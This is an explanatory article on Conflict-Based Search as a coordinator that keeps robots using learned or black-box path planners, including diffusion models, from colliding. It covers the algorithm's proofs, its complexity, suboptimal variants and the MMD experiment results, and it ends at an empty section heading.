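# Conflict-Based Search as a safety layer around learned multi-agent policies

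## Path planning for many agents, and what learned policies leave open

Conflict-Based Search (CBS) is an algorithm for planning paths for several robots, or other moving agents, through a shared space so that no two collide. Each agent plans its own path. A central program compares the paths, picks out a collision and forbids one of the two agents from being at that place at that time. That agent then plans again. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) developed the algorithm in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* for agents whose paths come from a conventional search program. Because the central program works only with finished paths, later researchers have been able to replace the search program with other planners, including neural networks.

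This matters in a building full of robots from different manufacturers. *Conflict-Based Search as a Protocol* (Veerapaneni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a future construction site, hospital or office with dozens of robots, each with its own body, task and planning software, which the maker may not want to disclose. Warehouses and factories already mix forklifts, trucks and mobile carts on one floor. As far as Veerapaneni and colleagues know, the most common approach today is for each robot to plan as though it were alone and replan when its sensors detect another robot in the way. This slows the robots down, takes planning time during a job, and can leave two robots blocking each other indefinitely. ISO 21423, an international standard published in October (ISO, 2026), covers communication between industrial mobile robots, the programs that manage fleets of them, and equipment such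 as lifts and automatic doors, but it does not address this problem because it excludes navigation and contains no safety requirements.

The question is whether a coordinator with no learned parts can keep such robots from colliding without access to the internals of their planners. This is hardest to answer when the planners are neural networks, because even the manufacturer cannot predict exactly which paths they will produce.

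### The path-finding problem

Most of the theory concerns a simplified version of the task, multi-agent path finding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) gathered its definitions, which earlier papers had often left implicit. The space is a graph whose vertices are locations and whose edges link neighbouring locations. On a warehouse floor divided into squares, each square is a vertex with an edge to every square next to it. Each of the *k* agents has a start vertex and a goal vertex. At each discrete time step, an agent either moves to an adjacent vertex or waits. A path is a sequence of moves and waits that takes the agent from its start to its goal.

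Let πᵢ[*t*] be the vertex of agent *i* after *t* steps. Agents *i* and *j* have a vertex conflict if they are on the same vertex at the same time, meaning πᵢ[*t*] = πⱼ[*t*] for some *t*. They also collide if they swap places in a single step (πᵢ[*t*+1] = πⱼ[*t*] and πⱼ[*t*+1] = πᵢ[*t*]), because they would have to pass through each other on the edge. Many authors call this an edge conflict. Stern and colleagues call it a swapping conflict and use "edge conflict" for two agents that travel along the same edge in the same direction at the same time, which the ban on vertex conflicts already rules out.

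An agent that has reached its goal usually stays there, so any path that crosses the goal afterwards conflicts with it. However, most search-based methods let an agent enter a vertex that another is just leaving, so a whole column of robots can move forward at once.

A valid solution consists of one path for each agent, with no conflict between any two. Valid solutions are usually compared by their sum of costs, which is the total number of time steps the agents need to reach their goals and stay there. Sharon and colleagues illustrate this with two mice, each three steps from its own piece of cheese. The two shortest paths add up to 6 steps, but both mice would reach the same vertex at step 2. One of them has to wait a step, so the lowest possible sum of costs is 3 + 4 = 7. Sharon and colleagues also assume that the agents are fully collaborative, so either mouse can be the one that waits.

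Real robots have width, need time to brake, and often cannot turn on the spot. Multi-agent motion planning, the continuous counterpart of multi-agent path finding, accounts for these constraints. Instead of a vertex, each robot has a configuration, which includes its position, orientation, speed and anything else that governs its next movement. A conflict occurs when two robots' bodies overlap at any instant. Veerapaneni's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Multi-Agent Motion Planning using Local Policies* (2026), treats path finding as the discretised part of this larger problem, and as directly useful in automated warehouses, where the simplifications roughly hold.

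In other settings, the simplifications cause problems, as *Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding in Continuous Time* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2025) explains. If all robots move in lockstep, a fast robot has to add artificial waits to stay in time with a slow one. The graph also has to be coarse enough that robots on different vertices never touch. The paper studies a version between the two problems, which keeps the graph but lets a move begin at any moment and last any length of time, and checks for collisions using the agents' true shapes.

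### Learned policies as planners

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's next action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns the rule by trial and error. The agent acts, usually in a simulation, and receives a numerical reward, for instance for getting closer to its goal. The training algorithm then adjusts a neural network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely.

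Veerapaneni and colleagues trained a policy of this kind to drive a single robot. Its inputs are an estimate of the distance to the goal, the distances to nearby obstacles along rays 30 degrees apart, and the robot's previous actions. It outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of short movements. A surrounding program builds a complete path by running the policy repeatedly, taking the most probable movement each time and backtracking at dead ends.

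A diffusion model produces the whole path at once. In training, the network learns to remove random noise from example paths. To generate a new path, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly until a usable path is left. The result resembles the examples, including their patterns of movement. For example, Veerapaneni and colleagues trained one such model on paths that visit an intermediate point before the goal, so that the robot would do the same.

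Either kind of network can serve as a black box, a component that others use only through its inputs and outputs. A planner may be treated this way because its manufacturer keeps its workings secret. Even when the code is public, nobody can work out from a trained network's many numerical weights the full range of paths it will produce. In both cases, a coordinator can send a request and inspect the path that comes back.

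A policy trained alone gives no assurance that a robot will avoid other robots. The policy just described receives no information about where other robots plan to be five seconds later, and its training could not have discouraged collisions with other agents because there were none. Two robots using such policies may therefore choose routes that take them through the same doorway at the same moment.

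How often this happens depends on how crowded the space is. Veerapaneni and colleagues generated 675 test cases with two to ten robots, mostly on maps resembling homes and offices, and first had each robot plan by itself. In 500 of the cases, at least one pair of paths collided. Some of the planners were conventional and others learned, so the result is weak evidence about learning in particular. It does show that competent planners working separately in tight spaces usually produce paths that the robots cannot all follow.

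Last-moment avoidance rarely worked when the robots' original paths conflicted. As a baseline, Veerapaneni and colleagues had the robots follow their separate paths under a priority rule. A robot that came within 0.1 metres of a higher-priority one tried to back up, and at 0.05 metres both froze. This succeeded in 87 percent of the cases in which the original paths were free of conflicts and in 9 percent of the others. The rule is crude, and a better one would surely score higher, but a robot that reacts only when another is this close has few options in a corridor.

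Training the policies together is the natural alternative, and many researchers have tried it. *Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 200 papers on path finding and found that tests of learned methods mostly involved 10 to 100 agents, while tests of classical methods went up to 1,000 and more. Scale is no longer a firm barrier, since Veerapaneni and colleagues point to a learned policy that handles 10,000 agents in congestion. But even policies with high success rates sometimes fail. Veerapaneni's thesis describes learned policies that choose one step at a time for each agent, and notes that these steps can collide even after multi-agent training. Designers therefore often add a shield, which checks each action as the learner chooses it and blocks or replaces any that would break a safety rule. Robots from competing manufacturers will also, in most cases,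 never have trained together.

### Why not plan for everyone at once?

A central program could avoid all this by treating the robots as a single large agent and searching for a joint plan. The difficulty is the number of combinations. Sharon and colleagues point out that if one agent has *b* possible actions at each step, *k* agents together have up to *b*ᵏ. On a square grid, an agent has five actions (moving in four directions or waiting), so ten agents have 5¹⁰ joint actions at each time step, nearly ten million, and twenty agents have about 95 trillion. The number of possible arrangements also grows exponentially, and ten agents on a 32 by 32 grid have roughly 10³⁰. Finding the solution with the lowest sum of costs is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case.

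Joint search has a second drawback when the planners are black boxes. The central program needs a list of every move each robot can make from every position, with its cost, but a black-box planner returns only finished paths.

Planning in order of priority takes much less computation. Robots plan one at a time, each avoiding the paths already planned. Each search involves only one robot, and a black box could plan for a robot if it accepted the earlier paths as moving obstacles. But earlier robots plan without considering later ones. If the first robot's goal is in the only doorway and it arrives early, a later robot that needs to get through has no path, even though the first could have let it pass before parking. Veerapaneni and colleagues regard such failures in congestion as a serious practical limit on the method.

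CBS also plans for one agent at a time, but it does not fix in advance which agent must give way. For each collision it handles, it considers both possibilities and records them as branches of a constraint tree. This often takes much less work than joint search, but the problem remains hard, and Sharon and colleagues describe cases where CBS does worse than joint search.

### Safety and progress

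"The robots should get where they are going without colliding" combines two requirements. The first is safety, which means that nothing bad happens, such as a collision. The second is liveness, or progress, which means that something good eventually happens, in this case that every robot arrives. In *Defining liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) formally defined liveness and showed that every property of a system's behaviour is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

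Safety and progress need different kinds of proof. Proving safety means showing that some condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. Proving progress means finding a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink forever, such as the number of steps left to the goal. Failures of safety are also easier to identify, because a collision happens at a definite moment, whereas a robot that has been waiting for an hour might still arrive.

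A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as the software newsletter Computer Things observes. Robots in operation can also avoid collisions without making progress. In a deadlock, they all stand still, each waiting for another to move. In a livelock, they keep moving but repeat the same few positions, like two people in a hallway who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Veerapaneni's thesis cites widely shared videos of Waymo's driverless cars in a deadlock and two Amazon robots in a livelock. A coordinator that prevents every collision by making a robot wait may well cause more deadlocks and livelocks.

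Combrink and colleagues define two relevant guarantees for planning algorithms. An algorithm is sound if it returns only solutions, meaning plans that take every agent to its goal without conflicts. It is exact if it returns only optimal solutions, for instance those with the lowest sum of costs. Every exact algorithm is therefore sound, but a sound one may return plans that are slower than necessary.

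Neither term implies that the algorithm will return a plan. A program that answers every request with "no plan found" is sound, because it never returns an invalid plan. An algorithm is solution complete if it finds a solution in finite time whenever one exists. Full completeness also requires it to report when no solution exists. Suppose two robots stand at opposite ends of a corridor one robot wide, with no side rooms, and each has the other's position as its goal. No valid plan exists. A complete algorithm stops and reports this, while one that is only solution complete may search forever.

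Even when a plan exists, "finite time" sets no deadline, so a user who stops the search after two minutes may have no plan. Soundness is a property of the plan alone, so a robot that slips, stalls or leaves its path can still cause a collision.

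## How Conflict-Based Search finds and resolves conflicts

CBS has the central program at its upper level and the single-agent planners at its lower level. Sharon and colleagues used A\* for the lower level, a standard search algorithm that finds a lowest-cost path by always extending the partial path with the lowest estimated total cost. Some of their proofs rely on properties of A\* that a learned planner may lack, so it matters where the proofs use each property.

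### The steps of the algorithm

The central program builds a constraint tree. Each node holds a set of constraints, one path per agent that obeys them, and the total cost of those paths. A constraint (*i*, *v*, *t*) forbids agent *i* from being at vertex *v* at time step *t*.

1. CBS creates the root node, which has no constraints. It asks the planner for a shortest path for every agent and puts the root on a list of open nodes.
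2. It takes the cheapest node off the list. If several cost the same, it prefers the one with the fewest conflicts, and after that the oldest.
3. It goes through the node's paths one time step at a time and compares the agents' positions. If it finds no conflict, it returns the paths and stops.
4. At the first conflict, say agents *i* and *j* both at vertex *v* at step *t*, it stops checking and creates two child nodes. Both inherit the parent's constraints and paths. One child adds the constraint (*i*, *v*, *t*) and the other adds (*j*, *v*, *t*).
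5. In each child, it calls the planner only for the agent with the new constraint. The other agents keep their paths, since nothing has changed for them. If the planner finds a path, the child joins the open list. If not, CBS discards the child. The search then returns to step 2.

CBS handles swaps the same way, except that the constraint forbids an agent from starting along a particular edge at a particular step. If three agents meet at one vertex, CBS splits on the first two it finds and resolves any remaining conflicts deeper in the tree.

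A constraint blocks a vertex for only one time step, so the planner has to track time as well as place. Sharon and colleagues therefore ran A\* over pairs of a vertex and a time step, skipping every pair that a constraint forbids. Among equally short paths, their planner chose one with few conflicts with the other agents' current paths, which roughly halved the total running time compared with choosing arbitrarily. The planner needs the other agents' paths only for this choice.

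### The two mice

CBS solves the earlier two-mouse example with three nodes. Mouse 1 travels from S1 to G1 and mouse 2 from S2 to G2, and their shortest paths meet at vertex D.

| Node | New constraint | Path of mouse 1 | Path of mouse 2 | Cost | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | S1, A1, D, G1 | S2, B1, D, G2 | 3 + 3 = 6 | both at D at step 2 |
| Left child | mouse 1 not at D at step 2 | S1, A1, A1, D, G1 | S2, B1, D, G2 | 4 + 3 = 7 | none |
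| Right child | mouse 2 not at D at step 2 | S1, A1, D, G1 | S2, B1, B1, D, G2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | none |

CBS first takes the root off the list and finds both mice at D at step 2. In the left child, the planner has mouse 1 wait a step at A1, so it reaches D just as mouse 2 moves on to G2. In the right child, mouse 2 waits instead. Both children cost 7. CBS takes the left one, finds no conflict and returns its paths without checking the right one.

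The constraint only bars an agent from one place at one time. The planner decides how to get around it, so waiting was the planner's choice and not an instruction in any node. Waiting at S1 would have worked as well as waiting at A1, and on a larger map a detour might have been quickest.

### Why the split loses no valid plan

When CBS splits on a conflict, the plan it is searching for remains allowed in at least one branch, because the two branches' constraints are mutually disjunctive. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (Li, Harabor and colleagues, 2021) defines two constraints, one for each of two agents, as mutually disjunctive if no conflict-free pair of paths violates both.

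The constraints in the mouse example meet this definition. A plan that violates both puts mouse 1 and mouse 2 at D at step 2, which is a conflict. Every valid plan therefore obeys at least one of the constraints and remains possible in the child with that constraint. Plans in which neither mouse is at D at step 2 remain possible in both children, so the search may do some work twice.

A split can easily lose this property. Suppose CBS banned each mouse from D at both steps 2 and 3 to save time. If mouse 2 passes through D at step 2 and mouse 1 follows at step 3, they do not collide, but their paths violate both bans, so the split would eliminate both plans that cost 7. In the left child, mouse 1 would have to wait until step 4 to enter D, and CBS would return a plan that costs 8. On a map where every valid plan depends on such close timing, the search could eliminate them all. CBS faces this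 difficulty in continuous time, where banning a single instant has almost no effect.

Li and colleagues use the definition as a rule for designing new constraints. CBS keeps its guarantees with any type of constraint, or set of constraints, as long as the two sides of each split are mutually disjunctive.

### What the proofs assume about the planner

Sharon and colleagues prove that CBS returns a plan with the lowest possible sum of costs. They say that a node permits a plan if the plan is valid and obeys all the node's constraints.

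A node never costs more than any valid plan that satisfies its constraints. Each path in the node is the lowest-cost path that satisfies that agent's constraints. A valid plan must satisfy the same constraints and also avoid conflicts, so it cannot cost less. This assumes an optimal planner, which always returns a lowest-cost path.

The other is that for every valid plan, at least one open node permits it. The root has no constraints, so it permits them all. When CBS replaces a node with its two children, at least one child still permits each valid plan that the node permitted, because the constraints are mutually disjunctive. This step assumes a complete planner, meaning one that finds a path whenever one exists. CBS discards a child if the planner fails, so if the planner stops before finding a path that exists, CBS may discard the only node that permitted a valid plan.

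When CBS takes a node off the list of open nodes and finds no conflict in its plan, it returns that plan. For any valid plan *p*, the list contained a node that permits *p* and has a cost no higher than *p*'s. CBS took the lowest-cost node on the list, so the cost of the returned plan is also no higher than *p*'s.

This conclusion can fail even for the mice if the planner is not optimal. Suppose the planner made mouse 1 wait two needless steps at S1. The root would then cost 5 + 3 = 8 and contain no conflict, since mouse 1 would reach D two steps after mouse 2. CBS would return this plan immediately, although a plan costing 7 exists.

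A separate proof shows that CBS finds a plan in finite time if one exists. In a node with cost *c*, no path takes more than *c* steps, so after step *c* every agent is at its own goal and no conflict can occur. A child never costs less than its parent, because an extra constraint cannot lower the cost of an agent's best path. This again assumes an optimal planner, since a suboptimal one could find a shorter path on the second search. Every constraint in the node therefore concerns a step no later than *c*, which leaves finitely many possible constraints. CBS also cannot add the same constraint twice along one branch, provided the planner returns paths that satisfy its constraints. The tree therefore has finitely many nodes of each cost, and because CBS expands them in order of cost, it reaches a valid plan after finitely many steps.

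The argument also requires waiting to add to a plan's cost. If the cost counts only distance travelled, as a measure of fuel would, agents can wait without raising it, and infinitely many nodes can have the same cost. Sharon and colleagues solve this by ignoring every node whose paths take more than |*V*|⁴ time steps in total, where |*V*| is the number of vertices. Any plan longer than that includes a step at which all agents wait, and deleting that step gives a shorter plan.

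Sharon and colleagues require any planner that replaces A\* to find a path or correctly report that none exists, never violate a constraint, and return an optimal result. To guarantee only completeness, Veerapaneni and colleagues replace the optimality requirement with a bound on the path's cost. The check in step 3 does not depend on any of the three requirements, because CBS compares the paths before returning them, whichever planner produced them.

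### Problems without a solution

The guarantee covers only problems that have a solution. Sharon and colleagues point out that CBS adds constraints forever when two agents must swap places with no room to pass, as in the corridor described earlier. Each constraint applies to only one time step, so an agent can wait or step back and forth, which delays the conflict without removing it. Every node therefore has a conflict, and costs rise without limit. This makes CBS solution complete, meaning that it finds a solution if one exists, but not fully complete. Combrink, Roselli and Fabian (2026), in *AOC-CBS*, also claim solution completeness for a recent version that handles mixed fleets in continuous time.

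Sharon and colleagues recommend first checking whether the problem has a solution. *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations* (Yu and Rus, 2012) provides a linear-time test for this. The test needs a graph of the places agents can occupy and the moves between them, which may not be available for robots whose planners are black boxes.

Walker and Sturtevant (2024), in *On the Completeness of Conflict-Based Search*, instead changed CBS so that it stops by itself. If all the agents return to an earlier arrangement with the same relative timing, the plan contains a loop. Removing the loop improves the plan, so an optimal plan never contains one. Their version treats each such loop as another kind of conflict and creates one child per agent, in which that agent may not repeat its part of the loop. They prove that this makes the search finite in the classic problem, and also when moves have different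 durations, provided the durations are rational numbers.

On a row of three cells where two agents must swap ends, the modified search stops after expanding five nodes. CBS could also stop once its tree exceeded the largest size that a solvable problem could need, but for these three cells that limit is on the order of 2¹⁶² nodes, a 49-digit number. The modified search requires a planner that can handle a more complicated constraint than "not here at this time". The planner must avoid returning to a vertex after an exact interval, and one built for ordinary constraints would need changes to do that.

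### How large the tree can grow

Even when a solution exists, CBS may take too long to find it. Each split creates two child nodes, each with one added constraint, so a tree of depth *d* can have about 2ᵈ nodes. Sharon and colleagues reason that, in the worst case, CBS must forbid an agent from occupying every vertex except one at every step of the solution. CBS therefore expands at most 2^(|*V*| × *C*) nodes, where |*V*| is the number of vertices and *C* is the optimal sum of costs.

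Gordon, Filmus and Salzman (2021), in *Revisiting the Complexity Analysis of Conflict-Based Search*, found a small error in this calculation and confirmed it with one of the original authors. Their corrected exponent is the product of the number of agents, the number of vertices and the step at which the last agent arrives. This exponent leaves out constraints on edges, which would raise it further.

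Either bound is far above what CBS usually needs. If each mouse has a single route from its start to D, the mouse problem has seven vertices and an optimal cost of 7. The 2015 bound is then 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion nodes, while CBS used three. Gordon and colleagues also derived tighter bounds, which are still exponential and which they describe as somewhat loose. One of these, for grids, does not depend on the size of the map, because an agent cannot use vertices too far away to reach and return from in time.

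How well CBS performs depends largely on the shape of the space. It works well here because the mice meet at a bottleneck. Suppose each mouse can choose among *m* equally short routes to D. Joint search with A\* considers every combination of routes and expands *m*² + 3 states. CBS expands 2*m* + 14 states across all its single-agent searches, because one constraint on D covers all the routes at once. With 100 routes per mouse, A\* expands 10,003 states and CBS expands 214.

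Open space has the opposite effect. In another example from Sharon and colleagues, two agents cross a small open area, and each has four shortest paths. All 16 combinations collide, but in different cells. When CBS bans an agent from one cell, the agent takes another shortest path and collides with the other agent elsewhere. CBS needs 11 nodes and expands 54 single-agent states, while joint search expands only 8 joint states. Li and colleagues show that the number of nodes grows exponentially with the size of the area two such agents cross, so even a two-agent problem can exceed a time limit.

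Tests on three maps from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins* supported this explanation. Sharon and colleagues compared CBS with two other optimal algorithms, and CBS solved the fewest problems on the map with large open areas and the most on the map with many narrow corridors. On an open 8 by 8 grid, CBS generated an average of 10 nodes for three agents and about 25,000 for sixteen. These averages exclude problems that at least one leading algorithm failed to solve in five minutes, including 36 of the 100 problems with sixteen agents.

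Long corridors are an exception to the rule that bottlenecks are easier. If two agents enter a long corridor from opposite ends, each ban makes one of them wait a step, and they then meet one step later or one cell further along. Li and colleagues found that the number of expanded nodes grows as 2^(*k*+1), where *k* is the length of the corridor, which gives about two million nodes for a length of 20. A long hospital corridor with robots coming from both ends can therefore be very hard for CBS, even though a doorway is easy.

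Li and colleagues addressed this by recognising such patterns and using stronger constraints. When two agents cross an open rectangle, for instance, one child node bars the first agent from every cell along the side where it would leave the rectangle, each at a specified time. The other child does the same to the second agent. These sets of constraints are mutually disjunctive, because any two paths that reach both sides at those times must collide inside the rectangle. One split then replaces an exponentially large tree. In their tests, such techniques reduced the number of expanded nodes by up to four orders of magnitude.

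Many of these techniques require a record of all of an agent's shortest paths, which a black-box planner does not supply. Veerapaneni and colleagues left out such improvements and expect that adding them would require giving the planners more inputs.

### Merging agents that keep colliding

If two agents conflict repeatedly, planning for them separately may take more work than planning for them together. Sharon and colleagues therefore extended CBS so that it can merge such agents into a meta-agent, a group that the upper level treats as a single agent. When the number of conflicts between two agents exceeds a limit *B*, the program merges them and calls a joint planner, which finds an optimal conflict-free set of paths for the group. With *B* = 0, the two mice merge at their first conflict. The joint planner finds paths with a combined cost of 7, and CBS creates no child nodes. With no limit,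 the algorithm is ordinary CBS.

After merging two agents, the program drops the constraints that came from conflicts between them, since the joint planner now handles those conflicts. It keeps the constraints that came from conflicts with other agents, but applies each one only to the agent that originally had it. Extending a constraint to the whole group could forbid a place that the other member has to pass through in the optimal plan.

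Intermediate limits on the number of conflicts allowed before merging usually worked best on harder problems. On the open game map with 40 agents, merging after more than five conflicts averaged about 5 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for merging at the first conflict and more than 50 seconds for ordinary CBS.

The joint planner has to know how every member of the group can move, so the coordinator cannot merge two robots whose planners are both black boxes. Veerapaneni and colleagues suggest that when several robots have to work together, for example to carry an object, their owner can instead supply one planner for the whole group, and CBS can keep that group clear of the other robots.

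### Greedy and bounded-suboptimal search

CBS does most of its work to prove that no lower-cost plan exists. *Suboptimal Variants of the Conflict-Based Search Algorithm for the Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problem* (Barer, Sharon and colleagues, 2014) introduces greedy CBS, which gives up this proof to run faster. Greedy CBS ignores cost when choosing the next node and takes the one with the fewest pairs of conflicting agents, because that node is probably closest to a valid plan. The planner can also be greedy and accept a longer path that avoids other agents.

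On the game map with many corridors, greedy CBS solved every problem with 250 agents within the five-minute limit, while ordinary CBS solved problems with up to 50. Greedy CBS's plans were often nearly as good. For 30 agents on that map, the average cost rose from 12,067 to at most 12,072 on the problems that all versions solved. The increase was proportionally larger on a crowded 5 by 5 grid with eight agents, from 37 to between 40 and 45.

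Greedy CBS gives no guarantee about cost, and it can also lose the guarantee of finding a plan. It can follow one branch forever while a valid plan lies in another, which ordinary CBS avoids by expanding the lowest-cost nodes first. Barer and colleagues restore completeness by assuming a known upper limit on the cost of a valid plan and discarding every node whose cost exceeds it.

Enhanced CBS (ECBS) lies between the two. The user chooses a factor *w*, such as 1.1, and ECBS returns a plan that costs at most *w* times the optimum. For each agent, the planner returns a path and a lower bound on the cost of any path that obeys the constraints. It picks a path with few conflicts from those that cost at most *w* times this bound. The central program adds up the agents' lower bounds in each open node and takes the smallest total, *L*. No valid plan can cost less than *L*, because some open node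 permits the optimal plan. ECBS then considers only nodes that cost at most *w* × *L* and chooses the one with the fewest conflicts.

With *w* = 1.5, the mouse problem needs no split. Mouse 1 receives its three-step path. The lower bound for mouse 2 is also 3, so its path may cost up to 4.5, and the planner can choose the four-step path that waits for mouse 1 to leave D. The root then contains no conflict, and its cost of 7 is within the bound of 1.5 × 6 = 9. On the corridor map, ECBS solved more than half of the problems with 200 agents while guaranteeing a cost within 1 percent of the optimum.

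This guarantee requires more from the planner than ordinary CBS does. If a black-box planner returns only a path and its cost, the central program cannot tell how much lower another path's cost might have been, so it cannot calculate *L*. The search can still imitate the preference for paths with few conflicts. *Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes some planners based on CBS and others based on ECBS. In the ECBS version, strong penalties steer a robot's path away from places that CBS has forbidden, and weak ones steer it away from the other robots' current paths.

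Veerapaneni and colleagues used greedy CBS for their mixed teams of conventional and learned planners because they cared more about finding a plan than about its cost. They ranked nodes by the number of conflicting pairs, used cost only to break ties, and stopped each search after 120 seconds.

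## Diffusion models as planners under Conflict-Based Search

*Multi-Robot Motion Planning with Diffusion Models* introduces Multi-robot Multi-model planning Diffusion (MMD), which uses diffusion models for the lower level of CBS. Such a model can implement plan(), the call that Veerapaneni and colleagues' protocol uses to reach each agent's planner. CBS sends the agent its constraints and receives either a report of failure or a path, together with the path's cost and its space-time volume. The volume is all the space that the agent's body occupies along the path, with the times at which it occupies it. Any planner that answers this call can take part, and Veerapaneni and colleagues treat MMD as a special case of their protocol.

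Applying the constraints to a diffusion model is the difficult part. A\* builds a path one step at a time and can skip any position that a constraint forbids. But a diffusion model produces all the points of a path together, and MMD's network has no input for a list of forbidden positions.

The researchers trained each model on paths of single robots. Each path has 64 points, evenly spaced in time, with a position and a velocity at each point. The path follows a pattern of movement specific to its map, such as circling an obstacle counterclockwise. Examples with several robots would have been much harder to collect, because each one requires solving a multi-robot planning problem.

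### A penalty for entering a forbidden place

To plan a path, the program fills the 64 points with random numbers and then normally runs 25 denoising steps. Each step has three parts:

1. The network takes the noisy path and estimates a slightly cleaner one.
2. The program calculates a penalty for this estimate and shifts the points a little in the direction that lowers it. This shift is known as guidance.
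3. The program adds fresh random noise, in an amount set by a fixed schedule, and passes the result to the next step.

The penalty is a weighted sum of three terms, which discourage jerky movement (weight 0.08), contact with fixed obstacles (0.02), and breaking the CBS constraints (0.2).

Suppose robots *i* and *j* collide at point *p* at time *t*. CBS creates two child nodes as usual. In one of them, robot *i* must stay out of a sphere around *p* during a short window of time. The penalty for breaking this constraint is

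J = Σ max(ε·*r* − *d*(Rᵢ(τₛ), *p*), 0), summed over the time steps *s* from *t* − Δ*t* to *t* + Δ*t*.

Here τₛ is the robot's state at step *s* of its path, Rᵢ(τₛ) is the space its body occupies in that state, and *d* is the distance from that body to *p*. The radius of the sphere is *r*, and Δ*t* is half the length of the window. The padding factor ε is at least 1. With a larger ε, the penalty keeps pushing the robot until it is some distance outside the sphere. The maximum with 0 means a robot outside the padded sphere gets no penalty.

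In the experiments, the basic maps were 2 units wide, the robots were disks 0.1 units across, *r* was 0.12 units and Δ*t* was two time steps, so the window covered five steps. The table below shows an invented example with these values and ε = 1. The first path runs straight through *p*, and the second is the path after guidance.

| Time step | *t* − 2 | *t* − 1 | *t* | *t* + 1 | *t* + 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
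| First path: distance to *p* | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | |
| First path: penalty | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Guided path: distance to *p* | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 | |
| Guided path: penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The weighted penalty, with a weight of 0.2, falls from 0.1 to 0.002. The guided path is much better, but it still enters the sphere at step *t* and breaks the constraint. The procedure doesn't prevent this because the other penalty terms and the network's tendency to reproduce its training paths can outweigh a small remaining penalty, and denoising ends after a fixed number of steps even if the penalty is not zero.

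Unlike the hard constraints that A\* obeys, this soft constraint pushes the path away from the sphere but does not prevent the path from entering it.

With soft constraints, a child node may contain the same collision as its parent, so CBS has to split on that collision again. Any plan it returns is still free of collisions between robots, because CBS compares the paths before returning them. But the proof that CBS finishes in finite time relies on it never adding the same constraint twice along a branch, which is no longer certain.

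### Five ways of placing the constraints

The researchers tested five variants of MMD, which use the same kind of diffusion model but place the penalties differently.

MMD-PP uses prioritised planning and penalises a robot for coming too close to the path of any robot that has already planned. MMD-CBS adds a sphere for each collision it handles. MMD-ECBS also applies the weak penalties mentioned earlier, with a tenth of the weight, to keep a robot away from the others' current paths.

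The other two variants, MMD-xCBS and MMD-xECBS, reuse earlier paths. A child node differs from its parent by only one constraint, so the new path will probably resemble the old one. These variants add a little noise to the old path, then denoise it for 3 steps under the new penalties, instead of starting from pure noise and running all 25 steps.

In all five, one call to the model produces a batch of paths, and the program keeps the one with the fewest collisions. The four search variants also expand the node with the fewest conflicts first, because there is generally no formula for how well a path matches the training examples. MMD-ECBS and MMD-xECBS therefore lack the bound on cost that ECBS normally provides.

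The next table gives the share of problems solved within 60 seconds on a map called Conveyor, where the training paths run through two narrow corridors. Each figure is based on only ten problems.

| Variant | 6 robots | 9 robots | 12 robots | 15 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD-PP | 70% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| MMD-CBS | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| MMD-xCBS | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| MMD-ECBS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
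| MMD-xECBS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The weak penalties helped most. Reusing paths also helped, mainly by saving time. With nine robots, MMD-CBS averaged 47 seconds per solved problem and MMD-xCBS averaged 33. No variant solved any problem with 20 robots on this map. On the Highways map, where the training paths all circle a central obstacle in the same direction, MMD-xECBS solved all ten problems with 20 robots.

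### A single model for all robots

An alternative is to train one diffusion model to produce every robot's path at once. The researchers trained such joint models for teams of 3, 6 and 9 robots, with an added penalty for collisions between robots. They compared these with MMD-xECBS in 300 tests, 50 for each team size on each of two maps.

Both methods solved every problem with 3 robots. With 6 robots, the joint model solved 62 percent of the problems on an empty map and none on Highways. With 9 robots, it produced no valid plan on either map, and its paths became erratic, with small loops and sharp turns. The paper's main text says MMD solved all 300 problems, but a table in the appendix gives success rates of 98 and 96 percent for 6 and 9 robots on Highways, which would mean it solved 297. In further random tests, MMD planned for up to 40 robots without collisions.

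The result is weaker evidence against joint models than it seems, because the researchers had no real multi-robot examples and built their training data by combining single-robot paths that happened not to collide. They acknowledge that their tests show only that learning from such data is difficult. The joint model was also faster when it worked, taking about 2 seconds for any team size, while MMD's time rose from about 3 seconds for 3 robots to about 11 seconds for 9 robots.

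MMD can also cover larger maps by joining several models, each trained on a small area. It generates the sections of a path in parallel and requires each section to end where the next begins. In 120 tests on maps of four or nine such areas, MMD-xECBS still produced paths that followed the local patterns, although it had four times as long to plan.

### Colliding plans and timeouts

MMD-PP sometimes returned plans in which robots collided, whereas the CBS-based variants failed only by running out of time.

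The models and the form of the penalty were the same, so the difference comes from what happens after a path breaks a constraint. Suppose the second robot's path still collides with the first robot's after guidance. MMD-PP keeps this path and moves on to the third robot. It never replans the second robot's path, so the collision remains in the final plan. MMD-CBS compares all the paths, finds the collision and splits the node, so it never returns a plan containing that collision, however often the model produces one.

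A model that responds poorly to guidance therefore slows CBS down, but in prioritised planning it can cause a collision. MMD-PP could avoid this by checking its finished plan and rejecting it if any robots collide, but it would then have no other branch to try.

CBS is not the better choice for every problem. In two further tests, robots had to cross the same obstacle-free space. In the circle test, robots start around a circle and swap places with those opposite them, so their direct paths all meet in the centre. The CBS variants had difficulty because they constrained this area one collision at a time, and many runs exceeded the 240-second limit. MMD-PP solved more problems because it gave each robot penalties for all previously planned paths at once, which let the robot go around the crowd, but it occasionally returned an invalid plan. The CBS variants did better in the weave test, where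 robots cross between opposite sides of a square and have less room to go around.

The researchers recommend considering MMD-PP for large teams in open spaces because it is fast, and MMD-xECBS for large teams in cluttered spaces. For small teams, they recommend a CBS variant because it guarantees that any plan it returns is collision-free.

### Obstacles the model has not seen

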